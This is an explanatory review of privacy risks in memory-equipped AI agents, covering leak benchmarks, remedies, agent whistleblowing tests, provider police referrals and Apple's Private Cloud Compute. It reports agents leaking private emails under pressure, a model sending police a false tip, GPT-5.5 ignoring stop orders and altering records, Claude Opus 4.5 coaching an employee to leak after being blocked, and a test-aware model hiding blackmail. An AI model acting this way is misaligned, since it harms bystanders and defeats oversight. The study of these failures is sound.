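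None of the three records is sensitive by itself, so a filter that screens each note as the agent saves it would probably let them all through. Xu and colleagues built a filter of this kind for categories that users want forgotten.

MemJoin, a test by Yang and colleagues, consists of 288 invented cases of this kind. In each, the secret links a person to a service, a place and a date, and the facts are spread over four or five sessions. The researchers used AI models to check that the full history revealed the secret but no single session did. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order and supplied up to five records to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to carry out an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, and it was instructed not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need.

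The model answered each task three times, and a case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the whole secret about the right person. The model disclosed secrets in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases when given the complete transcripts instead of a memory system, and in none when given no history.

The memory systems had often lost one of the facts that made up a secret or failed to retrieve it, so their lower leak rates don't necessarily mean they were better at withholding secrets. LangMem, which had the lowest leak rate, supplied all three parts of the secret in only 60% of trials. With some systems, the model also revealed secrets that it hadn't stated when it had the full transcripts. This happened in 15 cases with A-Mem.

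The links between records matter as much as their contents. Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that linked records, then looked at 207 cases in which the service, place and date were all still visible. Disclosures fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with the memory system MemGPT and from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem.

All the models that answered the tasks were small ones with openly available weights, and Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about a fifth of its tasks with any of the memory systems. A stronger model might be better at connecting clues, better at withholding them, or both. The results on other models don't show which. The larger of two Gemma models generally disclosed less than the smaller one and completed more tasks, but letting a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model reason before answering tended to increase both disclosure and task completion.

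### Leaks from working software

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) is one of two studies that used real software instead of a simulated workspace. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened accounts for two invented people with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They gave each account up to 83 personal details in ordinary conversation or pasted text. Only Gemini would send emails by itself in their tests. When they prompted it to send one, details from its memory reached the recipient at a rate of 31.9%, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. At least one email contained the names of family members, and others mentioned a miscarriage and heavy drinking.

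The researchers wrote prompts to draw this information out, so the rate is weak evidence of how often it would appear in ordinary emails. But they did show that a widely used product can send a remembered secret to someone outside the conversation.

Users may struggle to prevent this by deleting items from the agent's memory. When Jarin and colleagues asked the agents about one detail at a time, they recovered about 21 percentage points more of the details than the agents' visible memory lists contained. They also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five agents still disclosed something, on average in 2.1% of responses for Claude, the lowest rate, and 17.8% for ChatGPT, the highest.

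In the other study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord in February 2026. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant software whose memory files Feng and colleagues examined. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

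A researcher trusted an agent called Ash with a secret, and Ash revealed the secret's existence without being tricked. It posted on a public Discord channel that there was a secret and that it would "reply silently via email only". Shapira and colleagues found that their agents didn't reliably keep track of who could see which channel.

Other leaks took some persuasion. A researcher who didn't own Ash claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 email records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted private information. It refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when asked for the whole email, it handed over the number along with bank and medical details. Jarvis seems to have recognised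 the number as sensitive only when someone asked for it specifically.

Nobody can calculate a leak rate from a handful of incidents that researchers were trying to cause. The set-up was also unusually risky. In a later version of the report, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against letting several people use one agent. Families and offices may well ignore that advice too.

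### What discretion costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be discreet. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 with increasingly strict prompts. The stricter prompts reduced violations, but GPT-5 also left more necessary information out of its messages.

Goel and Gurevych had more success with three prompts they tested on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three prompts reduced leaks, and the agents included the necessary items more often. Part of that increase must have come from GPT-5.4, which had declined 42% of requests without the prompts. The wording may also have helped. One prompt told the agent to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing, whereas the strictest CIMemories prompt told the model to leave out anything it possibly could.

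The table gives results before and after each remedy. The rows from Yang and colleagues are for the A-Mem system. The two tests define leaks and usefulness differently, so their results shouldn't be compared with each other.

| Remedy | Test | Leaks | Tasks done properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompts about discretion | Goel and Gurevych | 38% → 13–15% | 63% → 79–86% |
| Separate AI filter that doesn't know the task | Goel and Gurevych | 38% → 10% | 63% → 23% |
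| Privacy instruction | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20% → 20% |
| Masking personal details in memory | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% → 0% | 20% → 5% |
| Retrieving only one record | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% → 0% | 20% → 13% |
| Separate AI filter that knows what the task permits | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% → 0% | 20% → 28% |

How well a filter works depends heavily on whether it knows the task. The filter without that knowledge removed things the recipient needed. The other filter had a description of what each task allowed, which the researchers had written in advance. Tom's agent would have no such description for a team update. The rise in completed tasks came mainly from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated private information, so it doesn't show that the filter made answers more useful in other ways.

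### Deciding before the model reads

A prompt asks the model to keep quiet about something it has already read. Liu proposes to keep the information from the model in the first place. When the agent records a fact, it attaches the list of people who were present. Before a later conversation, ordinary software compares that list with the people who are present now. If A is the set of people on the list and V is the set of current viewers, the fact enters the model's prompt only when

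V ⊆ A

which means that every current viewer was there when the agent recorded it.

For the biopsy, A contains Priya, Tom and the two other colleagues from the meeting. If the whole team is in a group chat with Tom's agent, eight of the twelve people are not in A, so the software keeps the biopsy out of the model's input and the agent can't mention it. If Tom and Priya are chatting alone, both are in A, and the agent can remind Tom to ask how it went. When the software can't tell who is present, it supplies only public information. A false memory can't spread to a wider audience either, because it keeps the list from the conversation where someone planted it.

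Liu tested the rule in 79 invented scenarios. No forbidden fact reached the model's prompt, and the permitted facts remained available in every scenario. In all 16 scenarios with unclear or conflicting evidence about the viewers, the software handled the uncertainty as intended. Liu acknowledges that the absence of forbidden facts follows from the way the rule works. The test checks that the software applies the rule correctly. The only comparison was with a system that included the forbidden facts by definition.

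The rule would not necessarily have protected Priya. Liu's software identifies the viewers from the conversation the agent is working in. If Tom asks for the update in a private chat, he is the only viewer, and he is allowed to see everything his agent remembers. The model can then read about the biopsy and put it in a draft for the whole team. Developers could close this gap by counting a message's recipients as viewers, but Liu leaves the safety of an agent's actions for later work. The messages in CIMemories were also drafts for somebody else, so the zero in 79 isn't evidence that the rule would have prevented those leaks.

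The rule also restricts only who receives the information. If Priya had told the whole team about the biopsy so that they could cover for her, the rule would allow the agent to bring it up with the same people in a discussion of her performance. Under contextual integrity, that would be inappropriate because the purpose has changed.

In other cases the rule is too strict. If Priya tells Tom about the biopsy in one chat and tells Ana in another, Tom's agent can't mention it when he and Ana talk, even though both know. Liu accepts this limitation and did not measure how much less useful it makes an agent. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested other rules about what an agent may recall and found that they can reduce inappropriate disclosure but make the agent less helpful.

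Liu assumes that the chat service correctly names everyone in the conversation. An audience list would be harder to make in a café, because a watch has no list of the people within earshot and the barista has no account by which the watch could recognise him later.

### Whose secrets the tests protect

Most of these tests protect the agent's user. The details in CIMemories come from the user's own life, and the secrets in MemJoin also concern the user. Jarin and colleagues chose to give the agents only text containing the account holder's own information, although it included the names of relatives. The HEAMS tests by Goel and colleagues cover only memory that a system holds privately for one person.

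Priya is in a different position from those users. Tom can read the draft before it goes out and delete anything embarrassing about himself, but she can't see it. He can tell his agent that he doesn't mind people knowing about his own health, but he has no right to make that choice for her. He may also be less likely to notice a leak that doesn't harm him.

The evidence on leaks about people other than the user is mostly anecdotal. In one of Goel and Gurevych's on-screen runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three people whom the user managed into a status update for a colleague. This closely resembles the biopsy example, but the scoring does not distinguish between types of forbidden information, so the results give no separate rate for leaks about other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, the emails that Ash handed over belonged partly to the people who had written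 them, and the mailbox that Jarvis managed included a message containing a secret about someone other than the mailbox's owner.

The closest thing to a measurement is ConfAIde, a 2024 test that, according to Yang and colleagues, includes sharing information among several people and summarising meetings. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time on it. The figure isn't specific to bystanders, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

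Researchers could use the newer tests to measure leaks about bystanders with fairly little extra work, by marking whose information each forbidden item is and reporting leaks of bystanders' information separately. Deciding what counts as forbidden would be harder. GPT-5 labelled the CIMemories details by playing people with different attitudes to their own privacy, but none of them was a bystander, such as a colleague whose biopsy the user knew about.

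## When an agent or its provider reports what it saw

Tom's agent exposed Priya's biopsy by accident. An agent with an email account may also pass something on deliberately, because it has read what looks like evidence of a crime. Or the provider may act instead, when its software flags a conversation and employees read it and decide whether to call the police. Those employees have at least read the conversation before the company reports it, whereas nobody has checked an accusation that an agent sends to a regulator itself. But the user may have thought the conversation was private.

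### Agents that contact outsiders

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) adds that the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but not to fill in forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them.

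The model sent a real police force a message that no person had decided to send. This wasn't whistleblowing, because the model was making up a task and had no wrongdoing to expose.

The evidence on deliberate reporting comes from staged tests with invented companies and crimes. SnitchBench, which the developer Theo Browne built in May 2025, gives a model an email tool and documents from a drug company that is hiding deaths in a clinical trial. One version of the prompt tells the model to "act boldly in service of your values". With that prompt, models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%, as Willison (2025) reports in *How often do LLMs snitch?* Claude Opus 4 and three other models contacted the government every time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

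Willison thinks the prompt explains most of this. When he ran a version of the test, Opus 4 emailed the US drug regulator, while o4-mini emailed only the company's compliance and legal staff. Opus 4 reported at least 12 deaths and o4-mini reported seven, although both had read the same four documents. The documents may give different figures for different dates, but someone who received only one of the emails would have had no reason to suspect that.

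*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) covers a wider range of staged misconduct and supports Willison's view. Whistleblowing rates varied widely between model families, and a prompt that nudged the agent to act morally raised them substantially. The rates fell when the agent had a more complex task, and also when it had extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it something obvious to do besides reporting. A developer therefore has a good deal of influence over whether an agent reports people, even without changing the model.

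*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in longer simulations. In one simulation, the agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his startup and has paid himself $35,000 without telling his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 first sent the investors a notice with the misleading figure Marcus wanted. It then found stronger evidence against him, passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and warned investors not to rely on the notice, even though Marcus had told it to stop taking actions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also warned the victims in some runs, but took care not to write in Marcus's name or send documents. The paper gives no rate for these warnings. In other runs, GPT-5.5 altered Marcus's records to hide the payment, so neither Marcus nor his investors could have predicted which of them it would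 help.

In another simulation, an agent called Atlas works at a fictional version of Anthropic. It finds evidence that a new model failed a safety test that the company is about to announce as a success, and its superiors tell it to drop the matter. Atlas itself sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in three of its 20 runs, six other models did it once each, and the remaining six never did. Twenty runs per model are too few to rank them. By the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use, a model with no disclosures in 20 runs could still have a true disclosure rate of about 16%.

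That count leaves out the most elaborate case, in which Claude Opus 4.5, playing Atlas, tried to email outside auditors but was blocked. It then gave a junior employee called Jenny a link to files she would not have found herself, and helped her word a post to outside researchers so that it looked like a routine question about methods. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), Lynch asked who is accountable for this, since nobody had told the model to leak anything or coach anyone.

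Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. Lynch and colleagues say they went looking for failures, so the rates may be too high. The rates could also be too low, because models may behave better when they suspect a test. When researchers suppressed an older Claude model's internal signs of suspicion, its blackmail rate in an earlier scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

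In all these tests, the agent had documents that pointed fairly clearly to wrongdoing. A recorder usually has less evidence. The barista's cheaper game could have been discounted or pirated, and a short summary might not show which. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes the documentation for Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic recommends against giving its models powerful tools in settings where they may see apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. An agent that listens to every meeting in an office and can send email could easily be in such a setting.

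### Refuse, or report through a channel

Both Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to refuse to help with wrongdoing but not to report it on their own initiative. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asked Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgement was not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. Lynch and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic prefers "raising concerns or declining to continue" to drastic action. They still find the constitution ambiguous about Atlas, because Anthropic also lists hiding risks from the public as an illegitimate way to use power.

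OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the wording Lynch and colleagues quoted in July 2026, OpenAI forbids a model to pursue additional goals such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

These rules protect users from an agent that has misunderstood them, but do less for everyone else. An agent that realises its user is tracking a former partner can refuse to help, but under these rules it shouldn't warn the partner. Under Anthropic's January constitution, Claude should still consider people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. The barista could expect the same from a stranger's agent, but couldn't expect it to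 take his side against its user.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies set up reporting channels for the agents that work inside them and train the agents to use them. For example, an agent improving training code discovers that an outside account can reach the company's unreleased models. It traces this access to its own user, who has also switched off the security alerts. Telling the user would only warn the culprit, so the agent sends the evidence to the company's whistleblowing team.

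The argument for having agents report misconduct is that human employees may lose track of the details as agents do more of the research, and that people can lose their careers for whistleblowing. Under the draft rules, the agent should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, and whether it lacks context that a human would have. For instance, if somebody has removed three safety tests as unreliable, the agent should first check the records, and report nothing if it finds that better tests have replaced them.

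Approved channels might reduce leaks to outsiders, since agents with more alternatives whistleblow less. But Atlas used its internal channels and went outside only after its superiors had rejected its concerns, so a channel may help only if the agent accepts the answer.

The proposal also acknowledges that agents could overwhelm reviewers with false reports, people could plant evidence to damage a colleague, a company could sabotage the channel, and staff might come to distrust one another and their tools. To avoid alerting a suspect, the agent might need a workspace, and perhaps a chain of reasoning, that its user can't see. A badly behaved agent could use that hidden space to scheme, so the proposal would let the company's monitors see into it.

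*AIs as Whistleblowers* answers the privacy objection less convincingly. It argues that the extra loss of privacy is probably small, because the agent uses only the access it already has and AI companies plan extensive monitoring anyway. This may be true for engineers at an AI company, who can read its monitoring policy. But the paper also suggests extending the idea to other industries, where agents would hear customers, patients and visitors who had no say in what the agent could access. Even inside the company, an agent would record silently, keeping secret evidence about its user while behaving normally towards them, and the paper leaves open how much staff should know about this.

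### From a message to an arrest

According to an arrest report, a woman in Florida told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. They said her statements went to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers told law enforcement. Deputies then detained her at her home. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The sheriff said she had told his officers that she uses AI like a "diary".

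Anthropic had not confirmed any of this when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) covered the case on 5 October. Anthropic does tell users that it uses detection and monitoring to enforce its usage policy, and its privacy policy allows it to give personal data to the police to prevent serious harm. So there is good reason to believe Anthropic monitors conversations and may report them, but the account of how it handled this one comes from investigators. As reported, their account does not include how Claude replied or what else the woman had written, either of which could change how her words should be read.

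Another Florida case is a stronger argument for reporting. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who allegedly typed detailed plans to murder his former girlfriend into ChatGPT. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. According to The Daily Wire, he was also harassing her in real life. OpenAI handed over two months of his messages, and a deputy who read them saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning. The woman couldn't protect herself from plans she couldn't see, but OpenAI could see them. However, the logs left out ChatGPT's replies, which might show whether the man was answering a question, continuing a story or ignoring advice to stop.

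OpenAI had previously decided not to report someone who went on to kill. In June 2025 its software flagged a ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met their threshold for doing so. The account belonged to the person who carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to a Canadian minister. She wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered now. After the attack, the company found that the killer had opened a second account, so the ban had not kept them off ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether reporting the first account would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given the police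 a chance to investigate.

### What the companies promise

The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. The rules on volunteering information come from Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The other rows come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's (2026) policies on government requests.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
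|---|---|---|
| When it may volunteer information to the police | It believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property | Conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| When it may answer a government request without a warrant or similar order | An emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death | An emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury |
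| Whether it tells users about a government request | Yes, unless the law forbids it or a rare exception applies, such as a child at risk | Yes, unless the law forbids it or exceptional circumstances apply, such as danger to somebody |

*Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for making a promise about government requests that is stronger than its privacy policy, which is the binding text. The comparison is a little unfair, because answering a police request is different from volunteering a report. But the privacy policy is loose, since it allows reports over serious harm to property, which is much less grave than imminent death, and doesn't require the harm to be imminent.

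OpenAI's threshold sounds stricter, but the company applies it flexibly because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary's letter shows how much depends on interpretation, since the same account fell below the threshold in 2025 but would have been above it in 2026. A user could hardly have predicted that from the words "imminent and credible". In cases of self-harm, however, OpenAI does not automatically tell the police about people who express suicidal intent, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

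The promises to tell users apply when a government asks for their data, but not when the company reports a user on its own initiative, as the Florida arrest report describes. The possible danger of warning a suspect in advance is a poor reason for never telling someone whom the police have visited and cleared.

Neither company has published enough to show how accurate its reports are. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no baseline and that regular reports will begin in early 2027. The most useful figure would be how often the police found a real danger after a referral.

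Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 but gives no figure for police referrals over violence. In the same six months, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. Companies ban accounts for many reasons, so this is not an error rate for threats. Anthropic reverses a fair number of bans when people can contest them, but someone whom a company reports to the police can't contest the report before officers arrive.

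### False alarms and lost confidences

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that ten of 10 million conversations with an AI system come from people who will commit serious violence. The software flags nine of those ten, along with 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers dismiss 99% of the harmless ones and report the other 100 to the police, along with eight of the nine dangerous ones. Only about 7% of those 108 reports concern someone dangerous.

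The software and the reviewers in this example are very accurate, but false alarms still outnumber real cases because harmless conversations are so much more common. For even half the reports to be correct, the reviewers would have to dismiss more than 99.9% of the harmless conversations they see.

Even with 100 false alarms for eight real cases, reporting is still worthwhile if stopping one attack does more than 12.5 times as much good as one false alarm does harm. A murder is surely more than 12.5 times as bad as a frightening visit from the police. But the calculation assumes that the police can stop every attack they hear about and that no visit goes badly wrong. It also counts a report as correct only if the person would have acted. Under the Florida law, a written threat can be a crime by itself, so the police could count an arrest as a success even if the person was never going to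 hurt anyone.

The calculation also assumes that people keep telling the system what they think. Some will stop if they learn that it might report them, much as Wikipedia readers avoided articles about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures. Many of those who stop will be harmless people who wanted to confide an ugly thought. They will lose that outlet, and the provider will no longer be able to direct them to help. Someone planning an attack can also go elsewhere, and Wilkins (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that with so many chatbots available, it may already be too late to prevent the next AI-assisted attack.

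On balance, reporting a specific and credible plan to kill someone seems right, and the former girlfriend in Florida is a good example of why. The case for reporting weakens as the threshold drops to include anger and dark jokes, because false alarms increase and more people have a reason to keep quiet. It would also help to tell users plainly, before they start treating the system as a diary, that staff may read what they write and pass it on.

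Recorders that listen all day would make false alarms more likely. Victoria Song's watch confused TikTok videos with her life, and a similar device could mistake a threat in a television drama for one made in the room. Apple says its servers store nothing from Siri Recap, which should leave its staff with little to review, but a provider that keeps transcripts could scan them as it scans typed chats. The people in the two Florida cases had chosen to use a chatbot, but a bystander who makes an angry joke near somebody else's note-taker has not agreed to be recorded and may never learn which device led the police to them.

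### Asking the agent

A worried guest can ask the agent whether it is recording. Under Anthropic's January constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it interacts with, which would include the guest, although it may decline to answer. OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec lists honesty and transparency among its five values. If an agent follows such norms, any answer it gives should be sincere, but the answer can still be false if the agent doesn't know how its own system works.

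An agent can know its instructions, its tools and the text it is receiving. If a transcript of the guest's words is arriving, it can say so. But it may not know what other software does with the same words. For instance, the companion pulse saves notes even when its model has chosen to rest.

The agent is likely to have even less information about its provider. OpenAI says it analyses what users write with tools including classifiers, other AI models and blocklists, and that human reviewers look at whatever these tools flag. This can all happen without the model in the conversation receiving any of the results. The provider can also change its rules after it has trained the model. A version of Claude trained before September 2026 could mistakenly describe Anthropic's old privacy policy as the current one.

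A truthful agent could tell the guest that its microphone is on and that it is keeping a summary. It could add that the provider's software may check the conversation, that staff may read anything the software flags, and that it can't tell whether either has happened. If it said "This is private", it would be claiming more than it can verify.

Secret whistleblowing would make it harder for an agent to answer users honestly. If a user it has reported asks, "Have you reported me?", the agent can't truthfully say no, and saying yes would warn them. It could decline to answer, but if it declined only after making a report, the refusal would reveal the report. It would have to decline every time, even with users it had never suspected, and that would probably make all of them uneasy.

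A provider could tell the agent more by accurately describing its monitoring in the agent's instructions. The agent would then be repeating the company's statement, usually with no way to check it. If the description were false, an honest agent would pass it on just as sincerely. The guest would learn what the provider wants people to believe, but would still need other evidence of what the provider does with the recording.

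## Proving what a recorder does with what it captures

A provider's promise that "We do not keep this" is hard to check directly, because a company that secretly kept a copy would look the same from outside as one that didn't. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, asks whether a service is private because of a promise about data or because of technical limits on what the service can do. Outsiders have a better chance of checking technical limits than a promise.

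### Isolated hardware

On an ordinary phone, the operating system can read almost everything in memory, so malware or a later update from the manufacturer could copy any audio stored there. Isolated hardware prevents this by giving one part of the chip its own memory, which the operating system can't read.

Siri Recap starts in this kind of compartment, the watch's Secure Exclave. According to Apple's privacy paper, which 9to5Mac quotes, a small AI model on the chip first detects whether anyone nearby is talking, without transcribing them. Audio enters the protected buffer only if the model detects a conversation.

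Isolation restricts who can take the audio, but the barista can't look inside the chip to confirm that it does. Isolation also protects only what stays in the compartment, and the condensed text leaves it for one of Apple's servers, which has to decrypt the text to summarise it. Apple's statement to customers that independent experts can verify its promise "at any time" refers to these servers, not to the buffer in the watch.

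### Identifying software from a distance

Remote attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, that identifies the software running on it. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24d and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8d, so changing one letter changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

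A phone can use this to check a server before trusting it with anything:

1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this the measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer has certified the key, so the phone can distinguish a genuine chip from an imitation.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement on a published list of approved software.
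4. If the measurement is on the list, the phone encrypts its request so that only a server it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

If an engineer added a line of code to copy every request, the hash would change, and phones would not use the server unless someone added the new version to the list.

### A list that nobody can quietly edit

The list therefore needs protection too. A company that could edit it in secret could approve a spying version for one afternoon and then remove the entry. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't change or shorten without leaving evidence.

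The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here H is the hash function, eₙ is the new entry and ‖ means joining the two pieces. If the operator alters the fifth entry, the fifth hash changes and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved the latest hash can detect the change. But checking an early entry is slow, because a phone would have to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. In a log of a million entries, that could take almost a million steps.

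A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H, and a phone wants proof that C is among them. The operator supplies three hashes: one for D, one for the pair AB, and one for the group EFGH. The phone hashes C and combines the result with D's hash, then AB's, then EFGH's. If the final hash equals the root, C is in the log.

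Each hash in the proof doubles the number of entries covered, so a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. A million entries take 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, which a phone can check almost instantly. A billion entries would take 30. With a similar proof, the operator can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

An operator could still cheat by showing one log to a journalist and a different log to everyone else, because each log would pass these tests on its own. To catch this, people in different places have to compare the roots they received. Developers can use the same methods to protect an agent's record of its own actions, but either kind of log is of little use if nobody examines it.

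### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, the system that writes Siri Recap's summaries, in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which the phone encrypts each request directly to servers whose measurements appear in a public transparency log. Other machines in the data centre pass the request along but can't decrypt it.

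Apple also removed tools that a data centre normally depends on. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, so an engineer can't log in to investigate an outage. Only metrics and log entries that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine. The server deletes each request after answering it. Its security chip creates new random encryption keys for the data volume each time the chip reboots and doesn't save the old ones, so anything left on the volume becomes unreadable.

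Other measures hide who is asking. A relay run by another company conceals the phone's internet address. To prove that it may use the service, the phone presents a credential that Apple signed without seeing its contents, so Apple can't trace it back to the user. Only a small group of servers can read each request, and that group is chosen without using information about who sent it. An attacker who took over one server could read some requests but couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it.

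Security researchers can examine much of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment where they can run a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac, change it and test it. They can also check that the log of software releases is consistent, download the compiled program for each release, and read the source code of certain important components. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes a user's request outside the protected system.

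However, a phone may accept a new release before any outsider has been able to examine it, because Apple committed to publishing each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if related software updates came out. If the release later turned out to spy on people, the log entry would remain as evidence, but the release would already have processed their requests.

### What researchers found

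The most thorough outside study is *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that it follows the published protocol. An outside check matters because the phone is supposed to reject unapproved servers, and Apple also writes the phone's software. The study tested iOS 26.2, which predates the version that Siri Recap requires.

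They also found faults in the credentials. A phone uses a long-lived token to obtain one-time tokens for individual requests, but the one-time tokens worked between two and five times. An extra value stored with each one could also link it to the long-lived token, showing which requests came from the same device. The risk is limited because only the server handling a request receives everything needed to make the link.

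Another fault better illustrates the limits of inspection, because reading the source code alone would not have revealed it. The code Apple published included a check of the long-lived token's signature, but the live servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had blanked out.

Outsiders also can't compile Apple's source code and confirm that it produces the programs on the servers. Apple publishes only part of the code, and its builds are not reproducible, meaning that other people can't generate a file with the same hash. Researchers have to study the compiled programs, and Apple has removed the names that would help them understand what each part does.

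Dittmar and colleagues found that the servers' answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as expected if the servers keep nothing. This is weak evidence of deletion, because a server that stored every request but never used the stored data would have given the same answers.

A researcher has already used the research environment to find at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the researcher, who works at the security company, found a way to redirect a server's operating data to a machine he controlled, for which he received $150,000. According to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, only an attacker with a privileged position on the network could exploit the flaw, and Apple has fixed it. The case supports letting outsiders inspect the software, but it also shows that software can be exactly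 what the company published and still contain a security flaw.

### Passing every check and keeping a copy

An attested server could also keep data on purpose. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model of Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from an iPhone's sensor and sends the raw picture to Private Cloud Compute for processing. The model's two test servers did the same visible job, but one secretly kept information from each picture. The researchers put both programs in the approved log.

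Across 27 photographs, both servers passed the same checks and returned byte-for-byte identical files. But the second server had kept about 48 kilobytes per picture as a gradient, a list of the adjustments that training on the picture would make to an AI model. A little arithmetic recovers a photograph from this list, even though it doesn't look like one. In the first layer of a simple model, the adjustment to a constant term is a number δ, and the adjustment to each weight is δ·x, where x is the brightness of one point in the picture. If the adjustments to two weights are 0.6 and 2.1, and δ is 3, dividing by 3 gives the brightness values, 0.2 and 0.7. Husain and Nguyen almost perfectly recovered the 64-by-64-pixel version that the model had received.

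A phone in this system accepts a server, B, on two conditions:

valid signature on m(B), and m(B) is in the log

where m(B) is the measurement. Neither condition states that B forgets what it reads. Someone has to establish that separately by studying the program.

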